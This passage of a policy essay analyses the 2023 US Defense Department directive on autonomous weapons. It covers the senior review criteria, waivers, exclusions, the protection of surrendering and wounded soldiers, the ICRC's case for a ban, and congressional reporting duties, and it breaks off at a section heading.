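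| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, training and doctrine allow it, along with lawful use |
| Time and area of engagements | The design keeps to what commanders and operators intend | No separate criterion |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate criterion |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
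| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests assess reliability and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate criterion | Training is adequate and controls are easy to understand |
| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | Use will be consistent with those principles |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

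The directive does not define non-targets, but for the sentry gun they would include shepherds, children and a returning patrol. The criterion is harder to meet for this gun than for one that shoots down rockets, because the people it must not shoot look much like the people it is meant to shoot. The reviewers have to consider the gun's "target selection and engagement logic" together with its planned use. If the gun fires at any human shape that crosses a fence, its software cannot tell an attacker from a shepherd. The Army might still satisfy the reviewers by putting the gun behind two more fences, in a strip of land no civilian has any reason to enter, but the same gun beside a village road ought to fail the review.

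However, the design only has to account for these risks in a way that fits the intentions of commanders and operators, and the directive doesn't limit how much risk may remain. The criterion also applies only in the first round of review, so no reviewer has to apply it if a ready-made gun skips that round. The tests before fielding should still reveal some of the same dangers.

None of the 14 criteria is specific to human targets. The sentry gun needs senior review because it selects people, but the reviewers apply the same criteria they would apply to a drone that targets tanks. Some may be more demanding for the gun in practice. Testing plans, for example, must meet "a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement, and a weapon that might kill the wrong person arguably needs more testing than one that might waste a missile on a decoy. But a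 drone that targets tanks might also hit a school bus, so this standard isn't reliably higher for weapons that target people.

The directive doesn't set a passing score either. Suppose that in tests, the sentry gun fires at one of every 500 dummies representing unarmed farmers. The reviewers have to verify that the tests assessed the gun's reliability in realistic conditions, but the criteria don't specify whether that error rate is acceptable. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but the directive doesn't call for a separate threshold for weapons that select people.

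The reviewers also do not have to find that the Army needs the gun. A guard with a remotely operated gun might protect the base just as well, and no criterion requires the Army to show that the guard would do worse. But the text does not require the reviewers to approve a weapon that meets every criterion. They could refuse because they see no need for the gun, or because they object to machines choosing which people to shoot.

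The AI criteria rest on five ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020. One calls for "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", which for the sentry gun could mean checking whether the software is quicker to flag men in local dress as attackers. Another calls for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A cruder gun that fires at anything warm and moving might not be subject to either AI criterion, because it arguably contains no AI.

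*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Officials acknowledged that the department's weapons and other projects with AI capabilities did not always adhere closely to its guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons for recognizing targets, so the AI criteria can have a practical effect if reviewers enforce them.

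### The working group

The 2023 version created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the reviewers in both rounds. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational test and evaluation, and four parts of the Joint Chiefs chairman's staff, including the chairman's lawyers. All must be federal employees or active-duty service members, so scientists and humanitarian lawyers from outside government cannot join.

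The group helps the reviewers consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests", a phrase broad enough to include the diplomatic harm of fielding a gun that selects people. It does not vote on weapons. It can also tell the Army whether the gun needs senior review and what problems are likely to come up, but only if the Army asks.

DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes Horowitz describing the group as "essentially a clearing house" for people developing weapons. Scharre writes that it supplies the bureaucratic machinery for the review process. The group should make the process easier to use, since program managers now have somewhere to take questions. It is less useful for catching mistakes, because an office that wrongly believes its weapon is exempt has no reason to ask.

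### When the targets change

Suppose the reviewers approve an autonomous drone that finds and destroys tanks, and the Army later wants it to attack infantry as well. Adding people to the targets of a weapon approved only for tanks would clearly be a substantial change in "intended target sets", so the Army would have to take the modified drone through both rounds of review.

It is harder to judge whether smaller changes require a new review. The reviewers might approve a drone to attack soldiers in an enemy uniform, and the Army might later want to use it against a militia that wears ordinary clothes. Both groups are enemy fighters, but the militia is far harder to distinguish from civilians. Moving the drone from open desert to a city could also require a new review, because the requirement covers substantial changes in operating environment.

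If the reviewers' first approval is for attacks on "enemy personnel", the Army can argue that it already covers the militia. That argument is much weaker if the approval is for attacks on uniformed soldiers in open country. The directive does not require the narrower wording or specify who decides whether a change is substantial.

Before the 2023 revision, Allen warned in his CSIS commentary that requiring a new senior review for every software update could make a formidable barrier insurmountable. He suggested that the reviewers approve a process for retraining and testing a weapon's software, and state in advance which new features would require another review. The 2023 version names the kinds of change that matter but does not require the reviewers to list them for each weapon. Such a list would be useful for the tank-hunting drone, and would obviously include the ability to select people.

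### The waiver

The Deputy Secretary can waive both rounds of approval and all 14 criteria in cases of "urgent military need", even for weapons that select people. If a massed infantry attack threatened an American outpost, the Deputy Secretary could let the Army field the sentry gun there without senior review.

The 2023 version may make waivers easier to obtain. Any one of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can request a waiver. The 2012 version named two under secretaries "and" the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, which could mean all three had to request it together. It also referred to an "urgent military operational need", and "operational" suggests a need that arises from a current or imminent operation.

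Neither version limits how long a waiver lasts. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defense bill, raise the possibility of open-ended waivers that persist for years. (The department must now notify Congress of each waiver.)

The 2012 version of the directive let the Deputy Secretary waive the review requirements "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 version drops that exception. Breaking Defense wrote that both versions let the Deputy Secretary waive "most aspects" of the review, but the 2023 clause covers every requirement in the section on senior review, including the two legal reviews. Read alone, the clause would let the Army field the sentry gun before any lawyer had examined it.

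A waiver by the Deputy Secretary would not remove the requirement for legal review. Paragraph 2.9.c of the 2023 version requires the military departments to ensure legal reviews whenever they intend to acquire, procure or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, and it is outside the section that the Deputy Secretary can waive. It also cites Directive 2311.01, the department's directive on its law of war program, and the waiver clause does not cover requirements in other directives.

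The Army would therefore still need a legal review of the gun, but the waiver could change when it happens and who takes part. Senior review requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding, both in coordination with the department's general counsel. Paragraph 2.9.c sets neither deadline and does not mention the general counsel, who could still get involved under a general duty to coordinate on significant legal issues. With a waiver, no under secretary has to verify that the legal review is complete.

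The directive does not explain why the exception disappeared. The drafters may have thought it redundant, since paragraph 2.9.c already requires a legal review. The old wording was still safer, because an official who reads only the waiver clause could now conclude that legal review is optional.

A waiver leaves in force the directive's testing rules and its requirement to design the gun for appropriate human judgment. But it removes the criterion on risks to non-targets, which appears nowhere else in the 2023 version. In the emergency at the outpost, the Army would still have to test the gun and have lawyers review it, but the directive would no longer require senior officials to ask specifically how the gun's targeting logic accounts for nearby farmers.

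### What never reaches the reviewers

Some weapons don't need senior review because the directive doesn't apply to them. Unlike exempt weapons, they also don't have to meet its standards for design, testing and human judgment, though other policies may impose similar ones.

Mines are the most important exclusion for human targets. The 2023 version doesn't define "mine", which could matter for newer designs. Suppose soldiers bury a launcher beside a path, where it senses people within 50 meters and fires a small munition at each of them. The launcher does much the same job as the sentry gun, but if the department treats it as a mine, nobody has to submit it for senior review. A device that aims at individual people probably counts as a weapon that selects targets, but the text doesn't settle the question.

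The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser- and wire-guided ones. A small explosive drone probably belongs in this group if a pilot watches its video feed and steers it into a soldier. If software takes over for the last few hundred meters, the drone becomes semi-autonomous. The directive's design and testing standards then apply, but the drone still doesn't need senior review, because the pilot selects the soldier.

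Cyber capabilities are outside the scope too, even if they choose their own targets and people could die as a result. Horowitz told DefenseScoop in January 2023 that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to this directive. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would exclude cyber capabilities only if they are "reasonably judged to be non-lethal in nature". It would still exclude mines and manually guided munitions.

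The directive also does not cover unarmed surveillance drones, but it applies once the military arms them. Human Rights Watch notes that early armed drones drew criticism for escaping proper review because the military had first deployed them for surveillance. It adds that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones extensively.

The reviewers first look at a weapon after early development. For the largest programs, formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the phase for maturing technology and reducing risk. By then, the Army could have built a prototype of the sentry gun, trained its software to recognize people and fired the gun at dummies on a range.

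This timing makes some sense because the reviewers need a reasonably definite design to assess. But the Army may have spent a lot of money before any reviewer asks whether the gun should exist. The Senate bill would move the first review to before a decision to enter "prototyping or formal development".

The Army can't avoid the second round of review by calling the gun a prototype. The 2023 version expressly defines fielding to include prototyping efforts and fast-track programs. If soldiers use the prototype to guard the perimeter of a base in a war zone, the Army has fielded it.

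Finally, a weapon can miss review because its developers misclassify it. An office might call a drone semi-autonomous because its operator selects "the fighters in the valley", even though the drone then attacks anyone with a rifle who enters the valley. The 2023 version calls for a written record when a weapon is exempt, and that record might show who made the mistake and when. But the directive does not require anyone to send the record to the reviewers or the working group, so the mistake could go unnoticed until the drone had killed someone.

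### What is publicly known about reviews

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or any such weapon had received a waiver. Two other explanations seem at least as plausible: program offices may have kept an operator in charge of target selection partly to avoid the review, or they may have wrongly classed weapons as semi-autonomous. Allen took the lack of applicants by 2022 as perhaps the strongest proof of the review's rigor, but it could equally mean that few offices wanted such weapons.

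Officials became less forthcoming after the 2023 version took effect, and the department did not explain why. At a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023, an unnamed defense official told Human Rights Watch and others that the department was constantly discussing whether particular weapons needed review, but would not comment on individual systems. Horowitz gave DefenseScoop a similar answer that summer. In September a spokesperson also declined to comment on specific weapons, and later had nothing to add about systems that had been through review or were still in it.

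The one positive sign came in August 2023, when a senior defense official working on autonomy and AI told DefenseScoop that "We have started that [3000.09] process". The official added that the matter was "not unclassified" and that the department was putting the new version's rigor into practice. This could mean that the reviewers had begun to examine a weapon, or only that the working group had begun to meet and advise program offices. Either way, the 2019 statement is no longer a reliable guide to what has happened since.

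The same month, Deputy Secretary Hicks launched Replicator, a program to field thousands of inexpensive drones within two years. Hicks said systems in the program were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, so its size alone is a poor guide to how many weapons needed review.

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. A month later, its *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found no public evidence that the Defense Department was using any frontier AI model (one of the most advanced general-purpose systems) inside an autonomous weapon. That does not rule out autonomous weapons that run on simpler software.

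In July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon. It mentioned reported projects that could eventually lead to one, including Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis. None of these accounts identifies a weapon that the reviewers have approved or refused, or that has received a waiver.

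## Surrendering and wounded people, and the case for a ban

None of the 14 criteria for senior review mentions soldiers who have surrendered. Neither version of the directive uses the words "surrender" or "wounded" or the term *hors de combat*, and neither explicitly mentions civilians. Protection for these people comes instead from the law of war, which both versions require commanders and operators to follow.

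The Hague Regulations of 1907, which bind the United States, forbid killing or wounding an enemy who has surrendered after laying down arms or losing the means of defense. They also forbid declaring that "no quarter" will be given, meaning that there will be no survivors. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect the wounded and sick. The fullest definition of *hors de combat* (out of the fight) is in Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States signed but never ratified. The article protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, as well as people who are unconscious, but anyone who commits a hostile act or tries to escape loses the protection.

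Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognizes, or in the circumstances should recognize, as *hors de combat*. That test is hard to apply to a commander who cannot see the person a weapon has detected.

The directive puts the duty to follow the law on people, so it does not require a weapon to be able to recognize raised hands. With a rifle, the person holding it can recognize them. The required legal review must address consistency with the law of war, so it might expose a weapon's inability to recognize surrender. However, reviewers generally consider whether a weapon's intended use is lawful, not whether every possible use would be. A gun that cannot detect surrender could pass if the Army had a plausible plan for using it lawfully.

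The directive's central safety concept, the "unintended engagement", also doesn't clearly cover surrender. If an operator selects a soldier who then surrenders, and the weapon kills that soldier anyway, someone could argue that the engagement was intended because the weapon hit the person the operator selected. The better reading is that it was unintended, because no lawful commander intends to target someone who has surrendered.

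### Three routes to the same soldier

An exempt defensive weapon gives a person on foot the most protection, because it may not select people as targets, regardless of what they are doing. A soldier who walks toward the base with raised hands does not have to rely on software to recognize the gesture.

The protection is weaker for people in or beside equipment. Suppose the driver of a truck attacking the base's gate stops and waves a white cloth out of the window. The exemption covers only the interception of attempted attacks, so the gun should stop firing at a truck whose driver has given up. But the gun's software may detect only a vehicle near the gate, in which case the driver's life depends on the operator noticing the cloth. The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels lacks the interception requirement. A robot boat's gun might therefore keep firing at a patrol boat whose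 crew had cut the engine and surrendered, and the paragraph that exempts the gun would not clearly rule this out. (The law of war would.)

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon selects the person to be attacked, and will usually have looked at them at least once, but that person may surrender or be wounded afterward. Suppose an operator selects the eight soldiers in the trench and sends a group of small munitions to attack them. The first explosion leaves one soldier unconscious, and another throws down a rifle and stands up with both hands in the air. The law of war now protects both of them, but under the directive they are still selected targets.

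If the operator is watching and the link works, the operator has to call off an attack on surrendering or wounded people. But the directive does not require the operator to keep watching, or to look again before each munition hits, and looking again would not help if an enemy had jammed the link. The rule that a weapon must break off when it cannot complete an engagement as intended helps only if the weapon can detect that something has changed. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell in flight either, but the shell lands soon after the crew fires it. A selected person whom a munition follows for half an hour has much longer to surrender, and the directive sets no limit on the time between selection and impact.

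An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review is the hardest to assess, because what happens to a surrendering soldier depends on what the reviewers required. Suppose an attacker drops a rifle 60 meters from the Army's sentry gun and kneels. Nobody looked at this person before the gun detected them. The reviewers could have required software that recognizes surrender, a loudspeaker that tells attackers how to give up, or a guard with enough time to intervene, but they could also have approved the gun without any of these.

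Two of the review criteria give reviewers grounds to insist on protections for surrendering and wounded people. Before formal development, reviewers must consider the risks to "non-targets", who ought to include people *hors de combat*. Before fielding, demonstrations must show that operators can use the weapon lawfully. A demonstration without a simulated surrender would be a poor test of that, but the directive doesn't require one. A waiver would remove both criteria.

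### The case for a ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It bases this recommendation on "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" and on the protection of civilians and combatants *hors de combat* (ICRC, 2022). It also wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to restrict the rest.

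The legal argument starts from the fact that an autonomous weapon applies force when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike (ICRC 2026). The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) argues that the law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful. It rejects the idea that a machine makes the "decision" to attack, much as Scharre and Horowitz did in their dispute with Gubrud. But the ICRC draws the stricter conclusion that if a person always makes the decision, that person must know enough about the circumstances to make it lawfully.

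In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of legal violations. The paper mentions wounded, sick and surrendering combatants as well as civilians, and warns that such use could violate the rule against denying quarter. Soldiers cannot surrender to a weapon that cannot recognize surrender, so sending such a weapon against a group of soldiers could in practice amount to denying quarter.

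Nobody can surrender to an artillery shell or a bomb either, and neither is illegal for that reason. But the ICRC's worry is stronger for the sentry gun, because the gun picks out individuals at close range, where a human guard would often see that someone had given up and would have to hold fire.

The working paper also warns that if armies develop these weapons, police and security forces may use them outside war, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. It adds that armed groups and criminals may acquire or modify them. No Pentagon review could prevent that once the technology had spread.

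The ICRC proposes that states prohibit autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines, which the United States has not joined. The resemblance reflects the ICRC's view that mines are unsophisticated autonomous weapons, whereas the directive excludes mines.

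In their 2023 assessment of the directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called for a similar ban on somewhat different grounds. They would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without "meaningful human control". Other autonomous weapons would be lawful only under such control. The clinic prefers "control" to the directive's "judgment" because control includes physically stopping a weapon as well as mentally assessing a target. For example, an operator may judge correctly that one of the soldiers in the trench has surrendered and still be unable to stop the munition.

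Human Rights Watch and the clinic had viewed the 2012 version more favorably. In their review, they called it "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons and described senior approval as a kind of waiver. That reading overstated the restriction. By 2023 they were calling the policy an inadequate response. They also worried that autonomous weapons could make repression easier, because an abusive leader who had them would not need to fear soldiers refusing to fire on fellow citizens.

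The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice" (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). When the UN and the ICRC renewed their joint appeal in August 2026, an ICRC expert objected that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations" (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026).

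### The US case for review without a ban

The United States has opposed new treaty law on autonomous weapons and offered voluntary commitments instead. Its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support, according to Human Rights Watch. The State Department issued a political declaration on military AI and autonomy in November 2023 that gained more support, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later.

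The main humanitarian argument against a ban comes from a US white paper of March 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service. It says that automated functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets can let weapons strike military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". If so, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths by forcing armies to use cruder weapons. The argument is plausible for a missile that can tell a radar from the apartment block next to it, but much weaker for people who have surrendered. Greater accuracy makes a weapon more likely to hit the soldier it selected, even if that soldier has since surrendered.

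A better argument for letting machines engage people is that a machine has no life to protect. A frightened guard may shoot a kneeling attacker who might be hiding a grenade. The Army could program a sentry gun to wait, because it can risk losing the gun, but it might not accept a gun that attackers could approach on their knees.

A second US white paper from 2018 defends flexibility, which is another argument for review. Reviewers can treat a gun in an empty border strip differently from the same gun in a village, which a ban cannot do. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the 2023 version had turned an amorphous review process into a procedure officials could follow. This also favors review, though officials following a workable procedure can still approve a bad weapon.

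Officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service. This concern could also support a treaty, since a ban that bound those competitors too would reduce the pressure. But governments would find it hard to verify such a ban, because a software change can let a drone attack without waiting for its operator.

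The two positions came into conflict in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, had reported that both countries looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules. Both did, and because the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, their opposition was enough to block a mandate for treaty negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States favored voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons.

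The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument", and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots criticized the result for delaying prohibitions on weapons that target people.

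Stop Killer Robots told Newsweek that 130 countries support a binding instrument, but its tally at the conference was 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution that drew attention to the challenges autonomous weapons raise, according to Asia Times. None of these figures measures support for a ban on targeting people. The experts' draft text of July 2026 contained no such ban. The ICRC complained about this in its working paper but thought the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. In December 2026, *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, urged states to revisit the idea of a specific prohibition.

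### Whether software can recognize surrender

Part of the disagreement is about what software can do. Even Horowitz, who defends the 2023 version, doubts that a machine could tell who is a combatant. Recognizing surrender may be easier, because people who surrender usually try to make it obvious. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes Australian research from 2018 on "minimally-just autonomy", which would set a minimum ethical standard by designing weapons to avoid protected objects and people who signal surrender. Such a weapon would only have to recognize some of the people who clearly are not lawful targets, without having to work out who is.

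This is a sensible minimum for any weapon that selects people, and including it would improve the directive. But wounded people may give no signal. Someone lying still beside a rifle could be unconscious, hiding or taking aim, and a thermal camera might show the same shape in each case. Pretending to surrender in order to attack violates the law of war, but soldiers who learned that a certain gesture stopped the gun would be tempted to fake it. Designers would have to choose between a gun that is easy to fool and one that sometimes shoots people who have surrendered.

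The US approach is to test the weapon and let officials decide whether the results are good enough. This would be more persuasive if the directive set a standard for recognizing surrender, or at least required testing for it. Better test results would weaken the ICRC's legal argument for a ban but not its ethical one, because even a perfectly accurate weapon would reduce a person to sensor data.

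### Whether limits on use are enough

Defenders of review can reply that commanders do not need clever software if they control where and when a weapon operates. The ICRC accepts much of this for weapons aimed at equipment. Its 2025 paper notes that militaries generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The directive sets similar conditions for exempt defensive weapons. The ICRC worries that these limits on use are eroding as militaries develop swarms and more offensive weapons.

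Such limits work less well when the targets are people. Two extra fences around the sentry gun could largely solve the problem of civilians by keeping shepherds away, but they would not protect an attacker who surrenders between them. A commander can sometimes choose a place with only soldiers in it, but any of those soldiers can become *hors de combat* at any moment, and the gun itself will wound some of them. Shortening the time the gun is active reduces the number of people who might surrender while it is on, but every firefight produces wounded people almost at once.

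This seems to me the strongest argument for a ban, or at least for requiring an operator to select each person.

It also applies only to autonomous weapons, because a ban of the kind the ICRC proposes would not cover most semi-autonomous ones. The ICRC's 2025 paper does not treat a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that someone has already defined. The munitions heading for the trench would probably remain lawful, and there would still be a risk that they hit someone who has just surrendered. It is less clear whether the ban would cover the drone that searches a town for a face in a photograph. The directive arguably classes it as semi-autonomous, but a photograph looks very much like a target profile that represents a person.

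### Whether the line at human targets can hold

A ban on targeting people also has to deal with people in vehicles. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target humans directly but allow them to attack tanks and warships, which normally have crews. The directive's limit to materiel targets draws roughly the same line, and both are open to the same objection. If it is wrong for a machine to select a person from sensor data, it is not obvious why a tank crew would have less right to object.

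The ICRC bases its answer on the risk to civilians. It wants to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location, and they can lose that status before a weapon arrives. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying passengers. Under this restriction, an autonomous gun could not engage a civilian pickup driven at the base's gate, although the directive probably exempts a gun meant to do so. Earlier UN drafts included the restriction, but the July 2026 draft does not.

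That answer explains why a tank is a safer target than a bus, but a tank is still a military objective by nature after its crew has decided to surrender, and it may look the same to a sensor. The ban would therefore leave a surrendering crew about as exposed to attack as the directive does now.

The line would still be useful because it would cover infantry, the people most likely to be near civilians and best able to show that they have given up. The ICRC's wording would also make it harder to evade the ban by programming a weapon to look for rifles or radios instead of the people carrying them. Such a weapon would still fire because a person was present, and its target profile would arguably represent a person. The directive's phrase "materiel targets" has no equivalent safeguard.

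## Who can change the rules and who checks compliance

The directive binds the Department of Defense, but the department can change it without a vote in Congress. A treaty of the kind the ICRC wants would bind the United States until it withdrew.

### Rewriting the directive

Any secretary or deputy secretary of defense can replace *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), as Kathleen Hicks replaced the 2012 version. They don't need a new directive to field a particular weapon that selects people, because senior officials can already approve it and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review.

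A rewrite would matter more than a single approval because it would apply to every weapon of a given kind. The change could be a single word. If the next version dropped "materiel" from the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, the Army could build, without senior review, a robot truck with a supervised gun that selects and shoots people who threaten the truck. Dropping the same word from the exemption for crewed bases would have a smaller effect, because that exemption would still cover only time-critical or saturation attacks, such as a massed infantry assault.

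A change in the glossary could be easier to miss. The 2023 definition of a specific target group excludes general classes of target. Without that exclusion, "anyone carrying a rifle in this valley" could arguably count as a group that an operator has selected, and a drone that hunted those people would be semi-autonomous. The limit to materiel targets would still be in the text but would not apply to the drone.

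The law of war would still bind American forces however the directive is rewritten. The limit on human targets has also lasted longer than its legal status might suggest. It has been in the directive since 2012, under presidents of both parties, and the officials who widened the exemptions in 2023 did not change it. This is some evidence that the Pentagon is content with the limit, but it is little guide to what a future secretary will want.

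### What the department must report to Congress

Congress has mostly required the department to keep it informed. The Congressional Research Service lists three such requirements, all from National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAAs), the annual laws that set defense policy. In each case the department reports to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

| What the department must report | Law | Deadline | In force |
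|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the directive, and the reasons for it | NDAA for fiscal year 2024, section 251 | Briefing within 30 days after the change | Yes, with no end date |
| Lethal autonomous weapons approved, refused, under review or excused from review | NDAA for fiscal year 2025, section 1066 | Report by 31 December each year, starting in 2025 | Yes, until 31 December 2029 |
| Any waiver, with the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration | NDAA for fiscal year 2026, section 1061, which created section 130g of title 10 | Written notice within 30 days after the waiver | Yes, with no end date |

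Section 130g began as a proposal and is now law. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* (2025) traces it to Public Law 119-60, dated 18 December 2025. (Title 10, which covers the armed forces, has two sections numbered 130g, so the number alone can lead a reader to the wrong one.)

According to AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), part of an online collection of AI laws and policies, Congress enacted the duty to explain changes on 22 December 2023, eleven months after Hicks approved the 2023 version. Section 251 therefore never required the department to tell the committees why it had dropped the rule on lost communications, or why the waiver clause no longer mentioned legal review. The next reissue will be the first that the department has to explain under Section 251.

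Section 251 covers changes to "Department of Defense Directive 3000.09" but, unlike the other two laws, does not mention a successor. If the department cancelled the directive and issued a new one under another number, the cancellation would presumably count as a change, but a later amendment to the new directive might not.

The annual report is potentially the most revealing of the three. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, it must list every lethal autonomous weapon that senior officials have approved, with dates, and every one that has received a waiver, is under review or has failed to get approval. These lists would fill in much of what the public doesn't know about senior review, but the law only requires the department to send them to the committees. Each report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

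The first report was due on 31 December 2025. The Congressional Research Service described the requirement three months later but did not mention whether the department had delivered the report.

Congress amended the annual report in the same act that created section 130g. Under the change, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the department must now report any lethal autonomous weapon that has received a waiver of "any legal review" under the directive, so the committees should find out if the Deputy Secretary tried to waive one.

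The amendment may also cover some exempt weapons. The department must list lethal autonomous weapons undergoing review under the directive, "including any legal review", and even an exempt autonomous weapon needs a legal review. A supervised gun that shoots down crewed helicopters might therefore be listed while lawyers are examining it. It would not appear later among the weapons senior officials had approved, because they would never have considered it.

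### What Congress may not learn in time, or at all

All three laws let the department act before it has to report. If the Deputy Secretary waived review for the Army's sentry gun on 1 March, the notice could arrive on 31 March, after the gun had been used to repel the attack it was meant for. An ordinary approval could go unreported for longer. If the senior reviewers approved the gun in early January, the department would not have to list it until the end of December.

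The committees can't veto a change, an approval or a waiver under these laws. They can call officials to testify, restrict money for a weapon or write a new rule into the next defense bill, but all of these take time. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver can last, but the department must state how long it expects one to last, and the committees can press the department to keep to that estimate.

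Unless Congress renews the annual report, after 2029 the department would still have to disclose a waiver for a gun that selects human targets, but not an approval of the same gun through normal review.

The annual report does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, including those that kill people whom an operator has selected. It also omits weapons that the department has wrongly classed as semi-autonomous, because program offices would not report them to the officials who compile the lists.

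The three laws also do not cover software that recommends targets for people to approve. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe a missile attack on an Iranian school near a military base that killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed old information in the Maven system, which still listed the school as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, although it was no longer part of the compound by 2016. "People failed to update a database," Baker wrote, adding that others had built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal.

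If Baker is right, the target was a bad one, but the weapon did not choose it. In that case, none of the three laws would have required the department to report the attack, even though software had helped put the people in that building in danger.

Congress can also send investigators, as it did when the Government Accountability Office looked at whether the department follows its own AI guidelines. Auditors could examine weapons that program offices had declared exempt, which the annual report does not require.

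### The June 2026 memorandum

President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It requires the Secretary of War to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to have it reviewed every year. In July Just Security described the update as pending, and by early December there was no public sign of a new version.

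The department could have issued an update without publishing it. It cleared the 2023 version for public release, but in April 2026 it approved a revised joint targeting doctrine that it did not publish. Section 251 would still require a briefing for the committees on an unpublished update. A missed deadline would be for the President and the Secretary to resolve, because the memorandum creates no right that anyone else can enforce in court.

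The memorandum does not mention human targets, the exemptions or senior review. It requires the update to respect the chain of command and to follow a general policy on military AI. One aim of that policy is "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who wants to deploy a system quickly could easily count senior review as one of those barriers. But the memorandum also calls for "rigorous oversight" and for AI systems that are reliable and controllable.

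The memorandum's definition of controllability is fairly undemanding. It requires only the ability to monitor a system and its results and to correct the system when necessary, and the Army's sentry gun could meet it. The President left the Pentagon to choose between an update that exempts the gun from senior review and one that keeps the limit to materiel targets, since either would be consistent with the memorandum.

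Yearly reviews could help keep the directive up to date. More than ten years passed between the 2012 and 2023 versions, and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). However, each review would also be an opportunity to loosen the directive's wording.

Noah Tan argued in Just Security that the directive needs tighter definitions but no overhaul. Tan also wanted the update to address what Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks. The directive classifies individual weapons, so if one agent finds a group of soldiers, another assigns drones to them and a third times the attack, it may be hard to say which is the weapon system, or when an operator selected anyone.

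### Senator Gallego's letter

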